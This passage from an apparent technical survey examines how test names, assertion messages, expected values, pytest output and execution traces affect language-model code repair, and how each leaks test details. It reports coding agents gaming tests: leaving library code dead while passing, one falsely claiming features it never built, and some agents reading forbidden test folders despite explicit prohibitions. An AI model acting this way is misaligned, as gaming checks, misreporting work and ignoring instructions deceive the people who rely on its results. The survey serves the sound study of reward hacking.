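Named results expose this kind of damage even if the names are only `test_1` to `test_10`, because the policy can see which tests changed. Descriptive names also hint at the specification. The original median function fails three tests, all for even-length lists. When the policy averages in every list, those three tests pass and six odd-length tests fail instead. From the names in these two messages, the policy can work out the whole rule, which is to average only in even-length lists.

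The wording of a test name affects which repair it suggests. `test_even_length` describes the general condition, while `test_four_elements` would suggest a special case for lists of four.

Evidence on how much test names help language models is limited. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, asked models to judge whether assertions in developer-written Java tests were correct, then replaced descriptive test names with names like `test0`. Accuracy fell by up to 6 percentage points for GPT-3.5-turbo and up to 4.3 for GPT-4o-mini, but changed by less than 2 for DeepSeek V3 and Codestral. Replacing the variable names too increased the largest drop to 15.4 points. The models could always read the rest of the test, so a test name may matter more when it is the only description the policy gets.

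Le and colleagues come closer to testing whether models can repair programs from test names alone. They had another language model write hints about groups of failing hidden tests without revealing inputs or expected outputs. One kind of hint described the input, as in "This failure occurs when the input contains duplicate values", which is about what a good test name would convey. Hints raised the share of programs repaired from 78.6% to 95.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and from 57.7% to 90.9% for Qwen3 Coder 30B. But the hints became more direct each time a model failed, and the most direct ones suggested a change to the code, so names alone would produce smaller gains.

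The repairs were also mostly limited to the failure in the hint. On average, a revision fixed 43% to 72% of the failing tests that the hint covered, while other newly passing tests made up only 7% to 11% of the suite. The ranges have different denominators, but they suggest that a policy given a list of failed tests may fix them one at a time instead of looking for a common cause.

A designer who chooses this level should check what the names contain. A name like `test_returns_2_5_for_1_2_3_10` would reveal as much as a message that prints the values. Pytest can create such names automatically when one test function runs on a list of cases, because it puts any numbers or strings from each case into the test's name. *Experimental Settings in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) recommends that studies report how detailed the feedback was and which test identities the agent could see, because such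 differences can determine the result.

### An agent that builds for the tests

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied how coding agents use test names and pass/fail results on a large task. The two agents were GitHub's Copilot command-line tool running Claude Opus 4.7 and the same tool running GPT-5.5. They had to rebuild a data table from Microsoft's Fluent UI, written for the web framework React, as a reusable component library for Angular, another web framework. They could read the original source code, which served as the specification.

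The researchers wrote 222 tests that operate the table in a browser, and the React original passes all of them. The agents could see each test's name, such as "checkbox appears on row hover", and whether it passed, but not its source. A browser can't display a library by itself, so the tests ran on a demo, a small application that is supposed to use the library's components.

Each agent had three runs under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total. In the first condition, it had no access to the tests, and the researchers scored its work afterwards. In the second, it could run the tests as often as it liked, but the prompt described them "as a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, the prompt dropped that warning and told the agent to read the names of failed tests, fix the corresponding components and run the tests again.

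Ma and colleagues then audited row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation in each library. They called a part dead if the library contained it but the demo used its own copy of the behavior, and absent if the library had no working version. The table gives each run's score out of 222, with the number of dead or absent parts out of four in parentheses.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
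|---|---|---|
| no tests | 177 (0), 165 (0), 189 (0) | 148 (0), 166 (0), 173 (0) |
| tests, with the warning | 222 (0), 222 (0), 222 (0) | 221 (3), 222 (3), 161 (0) |
| tests, without the warning | 222 (0), 222 (1), 222 (3) | 222 (3), 221 (4), 221 (3) |

The GPT-5.5 run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them. The 11 runs that used them all scored 221 or 222, but seven of these had at least one dead or absent part. In the run with four absent parts, GPT-5.5 put everything into a single file of 1,758 lines, with no library. It nevertheless said in its final message that it had implemented sorting, selection and resizing.

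To check the audit, the researchers disabled parts of the libraries by replacing the method that did the work with one that did nothing, then ran the tests again. In a GPT-5.5 run where the resizing code was dead, all 29 resizing tests still passed. In a Claude run where the demo used the library's resizing code, 12 of the 29 failed. Disabling each of the 12 dead parts did not change the results, while disabling any of three working parts made tests fail.

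All five GPT-5.5 runs that used the tests, with or without the warning, had at least three dead or absent parts. Claude, by contrast, kept every part of the library in use in all three runs with the warning and in one of the three without it. Even in those runs, it cut back on work that the tests didn't check. Its three runs without tests each included a package manifest, which Angular developers use to publish a library, and 10 or 11 files of its own unit tests. None of its six runs with tests included either.

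The demo code that Ma and colleagues print computes column widths by a general method rather than hardcoding them. More browser tests of the same kind would therefore probably have passed too, and the held-out gap would have stayed near zero. The agents put working behavior in the wrong place, and a test name doesn't show where in the code a behavior belongs. In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent said early on that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". The same could happen with the median if the task asked for a reusable function but the tests checked only what a small script printed. A policy could put the averaging in the script, leave the function wrong and pass every test.

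Hiding the tests' source kept the agents from copying expected values, except for a few that appeared in test names, such as "cell height is 34px". The agents could still tailor their work to what the tests checked. If the training reward had been based on these tests, a library that no other code used would have received the same reward as a working one.

The study covers a single task, with three runs per agent in each condition, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. Access to the tests was also not the only difference between the prompts, because agents with tests received a runnable set of examples from the React original, and the last condition changed several instructions at once. Some of the rise in scores must come from extra work. Claude spent 17 to 27 minutes on each run without tests and 65 to 221 minutes on each run with them, running the tests 35 to 114 times.

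The zeros in the first row also need careful interpretation. Those runs left no demo that the tests could use, so the researchers wrote one for each library and made it call the library's code. This almost guaranteed that there would be no dead parts, although all six libraries contained their own code for selection, sorting and resizing.

Ma and colleagues did not test an agent that received only a failure count, or only a verdict at the end, and they list both as future experiments. It is therefore unknown whether the test names caused the agents to build for the tests, or whether any result they could check repeatedly would have done the same.

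## Assertion messages and expected versus actual values

The name of a failed test identifies the faulty behavior, but not what the program did or should have done. An assertion message or a pair of expected and actual values can supply that information. For the median function that returns the upper middle element, the message was "for an even-length list, average the two middle elements", and the pair was "expected 2.5, got 3" on the input `[1, 2, 3, 10]`.

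### What the policy can do with the values

The expected and actual values together show the direction and size of the error. In this example, the answer is too high by 0.5. A function that returned the lower middle element would give 2, which is too low, and one that averaged the whole list would give 4. A bare `fail` would be the same for all three bugs. Given the input, the policy could work out the actual value itself, but it could work out the expected value only if it already knew the right method.

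Expected values also settle questions that the task text leaves open. Suppose the text says only "return the median of a list of numbers", and a test calls the function on an empty list. Raising an error, returning 0 and returning `None` are all reasonable, and the policy can't tell from the text that the expected value is `None`. Once the failure message shows that value, the honest fix is to add `if not xs: return None`, which looks exactly like a hardcoded answer because the rule appears only in the test. A designer can avoid this confusion by stating the rule in the task text.

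A worked example seems to add little when the problem description is already complete. *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) tested six language models on 1,651 problems from programming contest sites, in five programming languages. The prompts already described the input format, the output format and the constraints. Adding one test's input and output changed the share of problems solved in one attempt by at most about one percentage point for any model or language. However, the example was always the smallest test, and the model saw it before writing anything. A test that the model's own program has just failed should be more useful, because it contradicts an assumption behind that program.

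The third use of a pair is to check a hypothesis by hand. To test whether the function should average the middle elements, a policy can compute (2 + 3) / 2 = 2.5 and check it against the expected value without using an attempt. This pair can't rule out an average that drops the smallest and largest elements, but a longer list such as `[1, 2, 3, 4, 9, 10]` can, because its median is 3.5 and that average is 4.5. Printing several failing tests therefore rules out more wrong repairs, but it also reveals more of the tests.

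### Messages from the author and values from the framework

The test's author writes an assertion message in advance, while the test framework fills in the values when the test runs. Whether the framework can do so depends on how the author wrote the assertion. In JUnit 4, a testing framework for Java, these two lines make the same check:

```java
assertTrue(median(xs) == 2.5);
assertEquals(2.5, median(xs), 1e-9);
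```

In the first line, Java makes the comparison before it calls `assertTrue`, so JUnit receives only the value `false`. In the second, JUnit receives both numbers and prints `expected:<2.5> but was:<3.0>`. Pytest avoids this problem in Python by inspecting the assertion itself, but Python on its own does not print the value the program returned.

This difference may explain an odd result in *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o-mini inserted a logical bug into each of 50 Java programs and then tried to repair them. It repaired 43 programs when the feedback was only "The code is wrong. Please fix it." and 41 when it read the JUnit output, a gap well within chance. The tests all used `assertTrue` without a custom message, so the output for a wrong answer contained little more than a verdict and a list of calls. The bugs were also easy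 for the model that had written them, which left little room for better feedback to help.

None of the studies here isolates the effect of messages that authors attach to assertions. *FeedbackEval* comes closest, with written comments on faulty programs. GPT-4o-mini wrote one set of comments with the correct solution in view and another without it. Models repaired 62.9% of the programs when given the first set and 48.8% when given the second. When given only a fixed notice that the code was wrong, they repaired 53.1%, more than with the second set.

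An assertion message is more like an informed comment, because the test's author normally knows the correct behavior. But the informed comments were written for one particular faulty program and could include parts of the solution, so assertion messages would probably achieve less than 62.9%. A message can also suggest the wrong fault. If a test of the median function uses `[10, 1, 3, 2]` and its message is "wrong median for an unsorted list", the policy may rewrite the sorting, which already works, and leave the real bug in place.

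### Test output compared with a bare notice

*FeedbackEval* also compares test output with the bare notice. It gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4 and Qwen2.5 the same 572 faulty Python programs. These came from HumanEval (short, self-contained functions), CoderEval (functions from larger projects) and SWE-Bench Verified (real bugs reported on GitHub, limited here to those fixed within one function). Each model had one attempt to repair each program. The table shows the percentage of programs repaired, averaged across the five models.

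| Feedback | HumanEval | CoderEval | SWE-Bench Verified | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The code is wrong" | 79.6 | 36.1 | 43.5 | 53.1 |
| warnings from a code checker | 81.4 | 31.2 | 34.9 | 49.2 |
| test output | 85.9 | 40.4 | 47.6 | 57.9 |
| comment by a model that saw the solution | 89.0 | 41.1 | 58.4 | 62.9 |
| all four together | 90.7 | 43.7 | 56.4 | 63.6 |

Test output raised the repair rate by 4.8 points over the bare notice, with gains of 3.4 to 6.7 points across all five models. The output included failing inputs, expected outputs and error traces, so the gain can't be attributed to the values alone. More text did not always help. The code checker reports possible errors and style problems without running the program, and on the two harder sets models did worse with its warnings than with the bare notice.

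In a second experiment, the models had up to three rounds, with fresh feedback after each. The advantage of test output over the bare notice grew from about 4.7 points after the first round to about 7.5 after the third.

Lalonde and colleagues repeated the single-round comparison with two of the models on the 394 tasks in the benchmark's first version. Test output beat the bare notice by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 4.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o's gain from test output came entirely from CoderEval, where it repaired 42.1% of programs with test output and 35.7% without. On HumanEval it did slightly better with the bare notice (79.3% against 78.7%). The original experiment had found a 4.6-point advantage for test output there. One possible reason is that HumanEval tasks usually come with a clear description and examples, while a function from a larger project has to follow conventions that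 its description may not mention.

赤澤, 松本 and 吉田 (2026) found in *客観的指標に基づくローカルLLMのコード修復能力とモデル特性の分析* that the effect of detail varied greatly among ten open models with 3.8 to 46.7 billion parameters. Each model had up to ten rounds of repair on HumanEval. Pass-or-fail feedback alone produced no significant improvement over the baseline. Detailed feedback included the traceback, the input, the expected output and the actual output, and a further condition added instructions to explain the error and plan a fix. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B improved with each step, from 56% of tasks solved at baseline to 91% with details and instructions. Command R, a 35-billion-parameter model, fell from 75% to 68%, and Llama 3 8B did worse with detailed feedback than with none.

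Those declines are hard to interpret. The measure counts a task as solved if any program in the loop passes, so it can't fall below the success rate of the loop's own first programs. Either the first programs differed between conditions or the baseline also had repeated tries, and it's unclear which from the paper's description.

### When the same tests guide and score the repair

All of these comparisons count a program as repaired if it passes the tests whose output the model has just read. A program with a special case for each printed input would pass, so part of the benefit of test output may come from fitting the program to the tests. None of the three studies scored the repairs on held-out tests. The growing advantage over three rounds could mean that the model learned more about the task from each message, or that it added a special case each time.

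*What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (Zheng, Decugis and colleagues, 2024) uses a design that partly avoids this problem. It used the 165 test problems of CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems. The models read feedback from the public tests only, but a program also had to pass the private tests to count as correct, so writing special cases for the public tests would not be enough.

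The models could write up to three programs in a row. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when the model generated three programs and submitted one, and when it generated 300 and submitted 100 chosen by their results on the public tests.

| Feedback after a failed program | Llama 3.1 70B, 1 of 3 | Llama 3.1 70B, 100 of 300 | Llama 3.1 8B, 1 of 3 | Llama 3.1 8B, 100 of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
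| none (independent programs) | 27.3 | 53.5 | 11.9 | 28.0 |
| verdict | 28.8 | 55.9 | 10.9 | 30.9 |
| expected and actual values of failed tests | 29.5 | 56.2 | 10.9 | 29.5 |
| values of failed and passed tests | 29.5 | 55.0 | 10.7 | 30.4 |

Showing the expected and actual values from failed tests, instead of only a verdict, changed scores by +0.7, +0.3, 0.0 and −1.4 points. One problem is worth 0.6 points, so these differences amount to at most about two problems. Showing execution traces did no better.

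The gains in *FeedbackEval* may not all have come from fitting. The public tests in CodeContests are the examples printed in the problem statement, so the models had usually read the expected values before they wrote any code. The feedback added only which example had failed and what the program had returned. The problems are also much harder. Zheng and colleagues think that models fail them because they don't know how to solve the problem, not because they make a coding mistake, and seeing the expected and actual values can't give them the algorithm they need.

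They also standardized the variable names and compared each program with the one before it. The more detailed the feedback, the more similar the programs were. More detailed feedback led the models to edit their programs instead of starting again, which suits a small bug like the one in the median function but not a program that uses the wrong method.

### Wrong answers are harder to repair than crashes

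Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, sorted failures by the kind of error Python reported. Seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote programs for HumanEval and for 257 tasks from MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. After a failure, the model received the task, its last program and the error message, and could try again, up to a total of five programs per task. On HumanEval, the models eventually repaired about 77% of the programs with an undefined name and 66% of those with a syntax error, but only about 45% of those that failed an assertion.

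The first two kinds of message identify what is wrong with the code. An error such as `name 'n' is not defined` makes the repair almost obvious, while a failed assertion shows only that the result was wrong. This comparison doesn't isolate the value of the messages, though, because the faults also differ. A logical mistake would probably be harder to repair than a missing definition even with equally good feedback.

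Models repaired more assertion failures on MBPP, about 63%. Arimbur attributes this to the problems being shorter, which makes logical errors easier to diagnose. Another possibility is that failed assertions gave the models details missing from MBPP's task descriptions, which are often a single sentence. Since the same assertions were used to score the repairs, the result could reflect either a better understanding of the task or fitting the tests.

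In Nogueira and colleagues' feedback experiment, programs that crashed or failed to compile received the error message, while programs with wrong output received only a notice that they had not passed the tests and a reminder about output format. Two rounds of this feedback raised the share of problems solved in one attempt by 5 points on average. Most of the improvement came from fewer compilation errors, and the share of test runs that ended in wrong output rose by 1 point.

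Part of that rise must come from programs that now compiled but still gave wrong answers. The Python results are mostly free of this complication because Python programs almost never failed to compile. In Python, timeouts fell by 3 points and crashes by 2, while wrong outputs rose by 1. The experiment had no condition in which wrong answers came with values, so it can't show how much values would have helped.

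### Repair has to compete with new attempts

Olausson and colleagues compared self-repair with resampling in 2023 and found that the gains from repair were often small, and sometimes absent, once they counted the compute it used. According to Arimbur's summary of their results, GPT-4 benefited, but weaker models such as GPT-3.5 often failed to improve or got worse.

Newer models do somewhat better. Arimbur compared up to five programs in a repair loop with five independent programs on HumanEval:

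| Model | Solved with repair | Solved with independent programs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |

The two conditions also differed in how the models selected tokens. The models always took the most probable token during repair but sampled randomly when writing the independent programs, so the feedback isn't the only possible cause of the differences.

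Arimbur also reports that repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens than independent attempts, but this comparison favors repair. The repair loop stopped as soon as a program passed, while the independent condition always produced five programs. With Llama 3.3 70B, repair produced 236 programs and the independent condition produced 820. Each program used about 475 tokens with repair and 280 without, partly because a repair prompt includes the failed program and its error. Independent attempts that stopped at the first pass would probably have used fewer tokens than repair.

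The benefit of feedback also depends on whether the model reasons about it before writing code. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o solved 27.6% of the CodeContests problems with three independent programs, but only 23.1% when it wrote them in sequence and read the failures. With prompts that made it reason first, it solved 29.0% with independent programs and 31.5% in sequence. The largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, gained from feedback even without such prompts (35.4% in sequence against 32.9% with independent programs), and gained much more with them (40.1% against 31.8%).

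Arimbur found the same pattern on HumanEval. Over two rounds of repair, Llama 3.3 70B gained 6.7 points when prompted only for a corrected function and 12.2 when prompted to work out the cause first. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were 9.8 and 11.6. Some of the difference may be noise, because the success rate of the first programs also varied between runs. Still, comparing feedback levels without letting the model reason first may underestimate the value of detailed feedback.

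### The failed program can outweigh the message

Earlier experiments suggested that including a failed program in the prompt does more harm than stating that it failed. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this effect directly in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The paper compares the probability of a failed action before the model has tried it with its probability after the prompt records the action and the resulting error. Feedback that works as intended should lower this probability.

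The probability of repeating a failed attempt rose in every model. In an office simulation where the models called software tools, the failed call's share of the probability among four candidate calls rose from 0.06 to 0.54. To test program repair, Gumaan introduced a single fault into correct MBPP solutions and showed three of the models the faulty program with Python's real error output. They also became more likely to reproduce the faulty program. In both settings, the probability of repeating the failure rose by a factor of about 2.8 per token.

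To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgment that didn't indicate success or failure. Most of the increase remained, so that part came from the presence of the failed action, not from the error message. In program repair, the real error pushed the models slightly away from the faulty program, but the program's own text typically pulled them toward it about 61 times as strongly.

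In the tool-calling setting, shortening the error to its category or adding a hint about the correct arguments had no measurable effect on the probability that the model would repeat the failed call. Quoting the failed call in the error message made the model more likely to repeat it. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the increase, and in program repair the same change made the faulty program less likely than it had been before the attempt.

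These experiments measured repetition rather than successful repair. When a model with half a billion parameters attempted 24 complete tool-calling tasks, the changes that reduced repetition did not help it finish more of them. The effect also weakened as models got larger within each family, and Gumaan tested nothing above 1.7 billion parameters. Arimbur and *FeedbackEval* report gains for much larger models whose context also included the failed program, which shows that the tendency to repeat doesn't always prevent improvement.

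Gumaan's results also suggest that restarting from the task text helps only if the model samples its tokens randomly. When the tool-calling model always chose its most probable next token, deleting the failed attempt raised the share of failed calls that were exact repeats from 31% to 80%, because the same prompt produced the same call. Reinforcement learning normally uses random sampling, which gives a restarted policy a chance to write something different.

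An environment can also use the expected value to change the prompt. "Got 3" is of little use without the program that returned 3, but "`median([1, 2, 3, 10])` should equal 2.5" is useful on its own. The environment could therefore remove the failed program from the prompt and add the failing input and its expected value to the task text. This would give the policy a new example without repeating the old mistake, but it would also give the policy enough information to hardcode that test.

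## Tracebacks and execution traces

The expected and actual values show the policy that its program is wrong, but not which line to change. A traceback usually identifies that line if the program crashed, but seldom if it returned a wrong answer. In the second case, the output around the traceback can also reveal much more of the test than the two values do.

### Why a traceback locates crashes but not wrong answers

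A traceback lists the function calls that were still running when the error occurred. For each call, it gives the file, the line number, the function's name and the text of the line, followed at the end by the type of error and a message. If a test called the original median function on an empty list, Python would print something like this:

```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "/work/tests/test_median.py", line 42, in test_empty
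    assert median([]) is None
  File "/work/solution.py", line 3, in median
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]
IndexError: list index out of range
```

When the policy's own function crashes, it is the last call listed in the traceback, stopped at the line that failed. With the input `[1, 2, 3, 10]`, the function returns before the test compares its result, 3, with the expected value, 2.5, so the traceback contains only the test's line.

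Adnan and Kuhn explain the difference with a model from software testing, in which a fault becomes visible in three steps. The program runs the faulty line, the line corrupts a value, and the corrupted value reaches the output. A crash usually occurs at the second step, close to the fault, while an assertion fails only after the third. Some crashes come later. If the median function began with `xs = xs.sort()`, which sorts the list in place and returns `None`, it would crash on the next line, at `len(xs)`. In a larger program, the `None` could pass through several functions before causing a crash.

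Most of the failures that remain after models try to repair their code are also wrong answers. Adnan and Kuhn gave four Qwen2.5 models up to five repairs per task, with an error message after each failure. Failed assertions accounted for 79% of the remaining failures on BigCodeBench (1,140 Python tasks that use many software libraries), 93% on LiveCodeBench (175 competitive programming problems) and all of them on HumanEval. In earlier runs on BigCodeBench, failed assertions rose from 46.7% of all errors for a coding model with 7 billion parameters to 55.0% for one with 32 billion, so a traceback could locate a smaller share of the larger model's mistakes.

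### What pytest prints when the median test fails

By default, pytest prints much more than a traceback. For the median bug, the output would look roughly like this, shortened to one of the three failures and with numbers added on the right:

```
rootdir: /work/tests                                      <- 1
test_median.py ..FF...F..                                 <- 2

____________________ test_even_length ____________________ <- 3

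    def test_even_length():
>       assert median([1, 2, 3, 10]) == 2.5               <- 4
E       assert 3 == 2.5                                   <- 5
E        +  where 3 = median([1, 2, 3, 10])               <- 6

test_median.py:14: AssertionError                         <- 7

FAILED test_median.py::test_even_length - assert 3 == 2.5 <- 8
3 failed, 7 passed in 0.12s                               <- 9
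```

| Line | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| 1 | the directory that contains the tests |
| 2 | the test file's name and the result of each test, in order |
| 3 | the name of the failed test |
| 4 | the test's source, with its input, its expected value and the kind of comparison |
| 5 | the actual and expected values |
| 6 | the input again, and the call that returned 3 |
| 7 | the position of the assertion in the test file |
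| 8 | the test's name and both values again |
| 9 | the failure count |

Only the number 3 comes from running the policy's program. The input appears twice and the expected value three times, so removing any one line would leave both visible.

Pytest prints a failed test's source from the start of the test function to the line that failed, so a longer test reveals more. In pytest's *How to use fixtures*, a failed test's output includes an earlier assertion that passed but not a later one that never ran. If a test of a median function had eight assertions and failed on the seventh, the policy would see seven inputs and their expected values.

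The default output also includes the test's arguments. These can be fixtures, which are values that pytest prepares before a test runs, or the parameters of a test that runs on a list of cases. The failure demo in the documentation of pytest prints both the parameters and the source line that lists the cases. Suppose the author of the median suite had written three tests as one function:

```
____________________ test_median[xs1-2.5] ____________________

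xs = [1, 2, 3, 10], expected = 2.5

    @pytest.mark.parametrize("xs, expected",
        [([5], 5), ([1, 2, 3, 10], 2.5), ([3, 1, 2], 2)])
    def test_median(xs, expected):
>       assert median(xs) == expected
E       assert 3 == 2.5
E        +  where 3 = median([1, 2, 3, 10])
```

When one case fails, the output includes all three cases, even the two that passed. If the list also contained cases the designer meant to hide, the policy could read those too.

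### What the other settings leave out

pytest controls the traceback with the `--tb` option. Here is what the main settings print when `test_even_length` fails:

| Setting | Test source | Input | Expected value | Arguments and fixtures | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| default | start of the test to the failing line | yes | yes | yes | file and line |
| `--tb=short` | failing line only | yes | yes | no | file and line |
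| `--tb=line` | none | not in the line itself | yes | no | file and line |
| `--tb=no` | none | usually not | yes | no | file |
| `--tb=no -rN` | none | no | no | no | file |

The short setting makes little difference to this test, because the failing line contains everything. It matters much more for the test with a list of cases, where it drops the list and reveals only the case that failed.

The pytest manual describes `--tb=line` as one line per failure, such as `test_median.py:14: assert 3 == 2.5`. However, in the version 9 source code, this setting also prints the stored error text and the program's printed output. A designer who relies on it to hide inputs should check what it prints.

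With `--tb=no`, pytest's closing summary still contains the expected value, but the amount of other detail depends on where the tests run. In an ordinary terminal, pytest prints only the first line of the failure message, cut to fit the width. If it detects a continuous-integration server, a machine that tests software automatically, it prints the whole message, which for the median test includes the input on the second line. The same command can therefore reveal more on a training cluster than on the designer's laptop.

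The option `-rN` removes the summary but leaves the failure count and line 2 of the output above. The policy can still tell which tests failed from their positions in line 2.

Another option, `--assert=plain`, stops pytest from filling in the compared values. By itself it doesn't help much, because the default output still quotes the source line with 2.5 in it. Combined with `--tb=no`, it leaves the names of the failed tests and any message the author attached. This is close to the assertion-message level, although an ordinary terminal may cut off a long message.

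The pytest option `--showlocals` prints the local variables of every call in the traceback. If the policy's function crashes, these include that function's variables. If it returns a wrong answer, it has already exited by the time the test fails, so pytest prints only the test's variables, which reveal nothing about the fault. They can reveal the test cases, though, if the test stores them in a variable, even with `--tb=short`.

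Long values leak more slowly. When two lists differ, the default output shortens both and shows the first pair of elements that don't match, with their position. A policy that hardcodes answers could recover the expected list one element per attempt. The option `-vv` prints both lists in full.

### When the policy can open the test file

A file path reveals little by itself, but if the policy is an agent that can run commands, it can try to open the file and read every test in it.

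In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) measured how often agents read tests they could open. The benchmark has 89 tasks that an agent solves by typing commands in a terminal. For each task, the researchers put the tests and a reference solution in an `admin/` folder in the agent's file system, and a monitor recorded every access. Five agents attempted the tasks under five versions of the prompt. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent read the tests.

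| Instruction added to the prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 34 | 31 | 23 | 45 | 41 |
| avoid unintended ways to solve the task | 16 | 17 | 12 | 25 | 55 |
| avoid exploiting an information leak | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 41 |
| do not access files with solutions or tests | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| do not read `admin/` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 16 |

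The first row doesn't necessarily show misconduct. Roth and colleagues describe the folder's readme as a sign not to explore it, but the text they print only explains what the folder contains. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reported at the end that it had read the test file and offered to redo the task without it. That file contained a complete reference implementation, far more than a failure message would have revealed.

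The agents' behavior in the later rows is harder to excuse. A specific prohibition almost entirely stopped four of the five agents from reading the tests, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still read them in 16% of runs after being told not to read the folder. GLM-5.2 ran scripts in the folder and then reasoned that the instruction forbade only reading them. A designer also has to know about a leak before writing a prohibition that specific. It is safer to keep the test files where the policy's commands can't reach them.

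The experiment did not vary the failure output. The folder was inside the agent's file system, so agents could find it without a path from a traceback. With the general warning in the second row, half of the first accesses to the folder came in the first quarter of the run, which suggests that agents often found it while looking around. A printed path should matter more when the tests are somewhere an agent wouldn't normally look.

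The monitor also recorded only accesses to the planted folder, so it missed any other shortcuts. Reading tests is also different from hardcoding their expected answers. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models on a second benchmark, whose tests contradict the task description so that code can pass only by special-casing the tests. GLM-5.2, which had read the planted files most often of the four, cheated least on this benchmark.

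### Writing the values into the program

An execution trace supplies what the traceback of a wrong answer lacks, the values inside a call that has already ended. Suppose the policy had written the median function differently, removing the smallest and largest numbers until one or two remain. With a trace in the style of Adnan and Kuhn, it would read this:

```python
def median(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)       # xs = [1, 2, 3, 10]
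    while len(xs) > 2:
        xs = xs[1:-1]     # xs = [2, 3]
    return xs[-1]
```

The comment `xs = [2, 3]` is directly above a line that returns only the last element, so the mistake is easy to see. If the function instead returned the mean of the whole list, the trace would show a correct calculation of 4 and no sign of the mistake, which is in the choice of formula.

Adnan and Kuhn's tracer lists the values each assignment produced, the values each loop variable took, and the loop iterations in which the program reached a branch. It shortens long sequences to the first four and last two values and limits the trace to 6,000 characters. The tracer handles only failed assertions on visible tests, since a crash already has a useful traceback.

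The prompt also contains the failing input and the expected and actual outputs, which give the policy enough information to hardcode the test. Leaving those lines out would not hide the input, because the trace also contains it.

### Traces compared with new attempts

Adnan and Kuhn tested traces on tasks that their ordinary repair loop had not solved after six programs and where the last program failed an assertion. They used the Qwen2.5 Instruct models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Counting each model's tasks separately, there were 1,014 such tasks on BigCodeBench, 40 on HumanEval and 449 on LiveCodeBench.

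Each model could then write up to six more programs per task. In two conditions, it started afresh and read a trace after each failed assertion on a visible test. One condition provided a trace for only the first failing test, and the other for every failing visible test. In the third condition, the model resampled six times. The table shows how many tasks the models solved.

| Benchmark | Unsolved tasks | One trace | All traces | Resampling |
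|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 299 | 261 | 227 |
| HumanEval | 40 | 21 | 18 | 20 |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 22 | 20 | 29 |

On BigCodeBench, the models solved 29.5% of the tasks with one trace and 22.4% with resampling. The paper's abstract gives 26.7% for one trace, but the four models' solved tasks add up to 299, so 29.5% is the figure to use. The difference of 72 tasks is hard to attribute to chance, although the total can count a task up to four times, once for each model. On the other two benchmarks, the differences between one trace and resampling are well within what chance could produce.

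On BigCodeBench, the advantage of a trace over resampling was larger for the bigger models. Resampling solved 26% of the tasks left unsolved by the smallest model but only 16% of those left by the largest, while one trace solved 27% to 33% for every size. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that a capable model tends to write the same wrong program again unless the prompt changes. Larger models also leave harder tasks unsolved, which may contribute to the lower resampling rate.

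Across all of BigCodeBench, the gain is modest. The repair loop alone solved 71.9% of tasks, adding resampling raised this to 76.8%, and adding one trace raised it to 78.4%.

Even that gain may not come from the traces. The models in the trace conditions received the input, the expected value and the actual value as well as the trace, while the resampling models received no feedback. A second run of the ordinary repair loop, starting from a new first program, might have solved many of the same tasks, but nobody ran one. About 96 of the 299 successes came from the new first program, before the model had received any feedback.

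Hardcoding may also explain some of the gain from traces. All the tests in BigCodeBench and HumanEval are visible, so a program with special cases for the printed inputs would count as solved. LiveCodeBench has hidden tests, and traces didn't help there, which is what one would expect if some of the gain came from fitting the tests.

One result counts against this explanation. Adnan and Kuhn also scored the LiveCodeBench programs on the public tests alone, where special cases would have been enough to pass. The ordinary loop passed all the public tests on 27.8% of the tasks, and the loop with one trace on 28.5%. If the models had been hardcoding the values they read, the second figure should have been much higher.

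Adnan and Kuhn prefer Zheng and colleagues' explanation for similar results, which is that models fail contest problems because they don't know how to solve them, so the trace records code that correctly implements the wrong approach. Their evidence for this explanation is indirect, because Adnan and Kuhn did not label the causes of failure.

### More changes to the code, but few repairs

Traces most clearly affected how often a model resubmitted an identical program. The table compares the ordinary repair loop with the loop that showed one trace.

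| Share of repair attempts | BigCodeBench, ordinary | BigCodeBench, one trace | HumanEval, ordinary | HumanEval, one trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| identical to the previous program | 28% | 8% | 23% | 6% |
| more tests pass than before | 13% | 17% | 12% | 24% |
| fewer tests pass than before | 7% | 7% | 11% | 14% |

On BigCodeBench, the share of identical resubmissions fell by 20 percentage points, but the share of attempts that passed more tests rose by only 4. Most of the new edits did not change the number of tests the program passed.

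The comparison also makes the traces look more effective than they are. It uses only tasks on which the ordinary loop had failed six times, and a loop stuck on one program is more likely to fail that often. Some of the repetition would probably have disappeared in any second run, even one without traces.

Showing every trace reduced repetition about as much as showing one, but led to fewer repairs on all three benchmarks. The exception was the 32-billion-parameter model on BigCodeBench, which did slightly better with all the traces. The models also referred to the traces less often in their replies when shown all of them.

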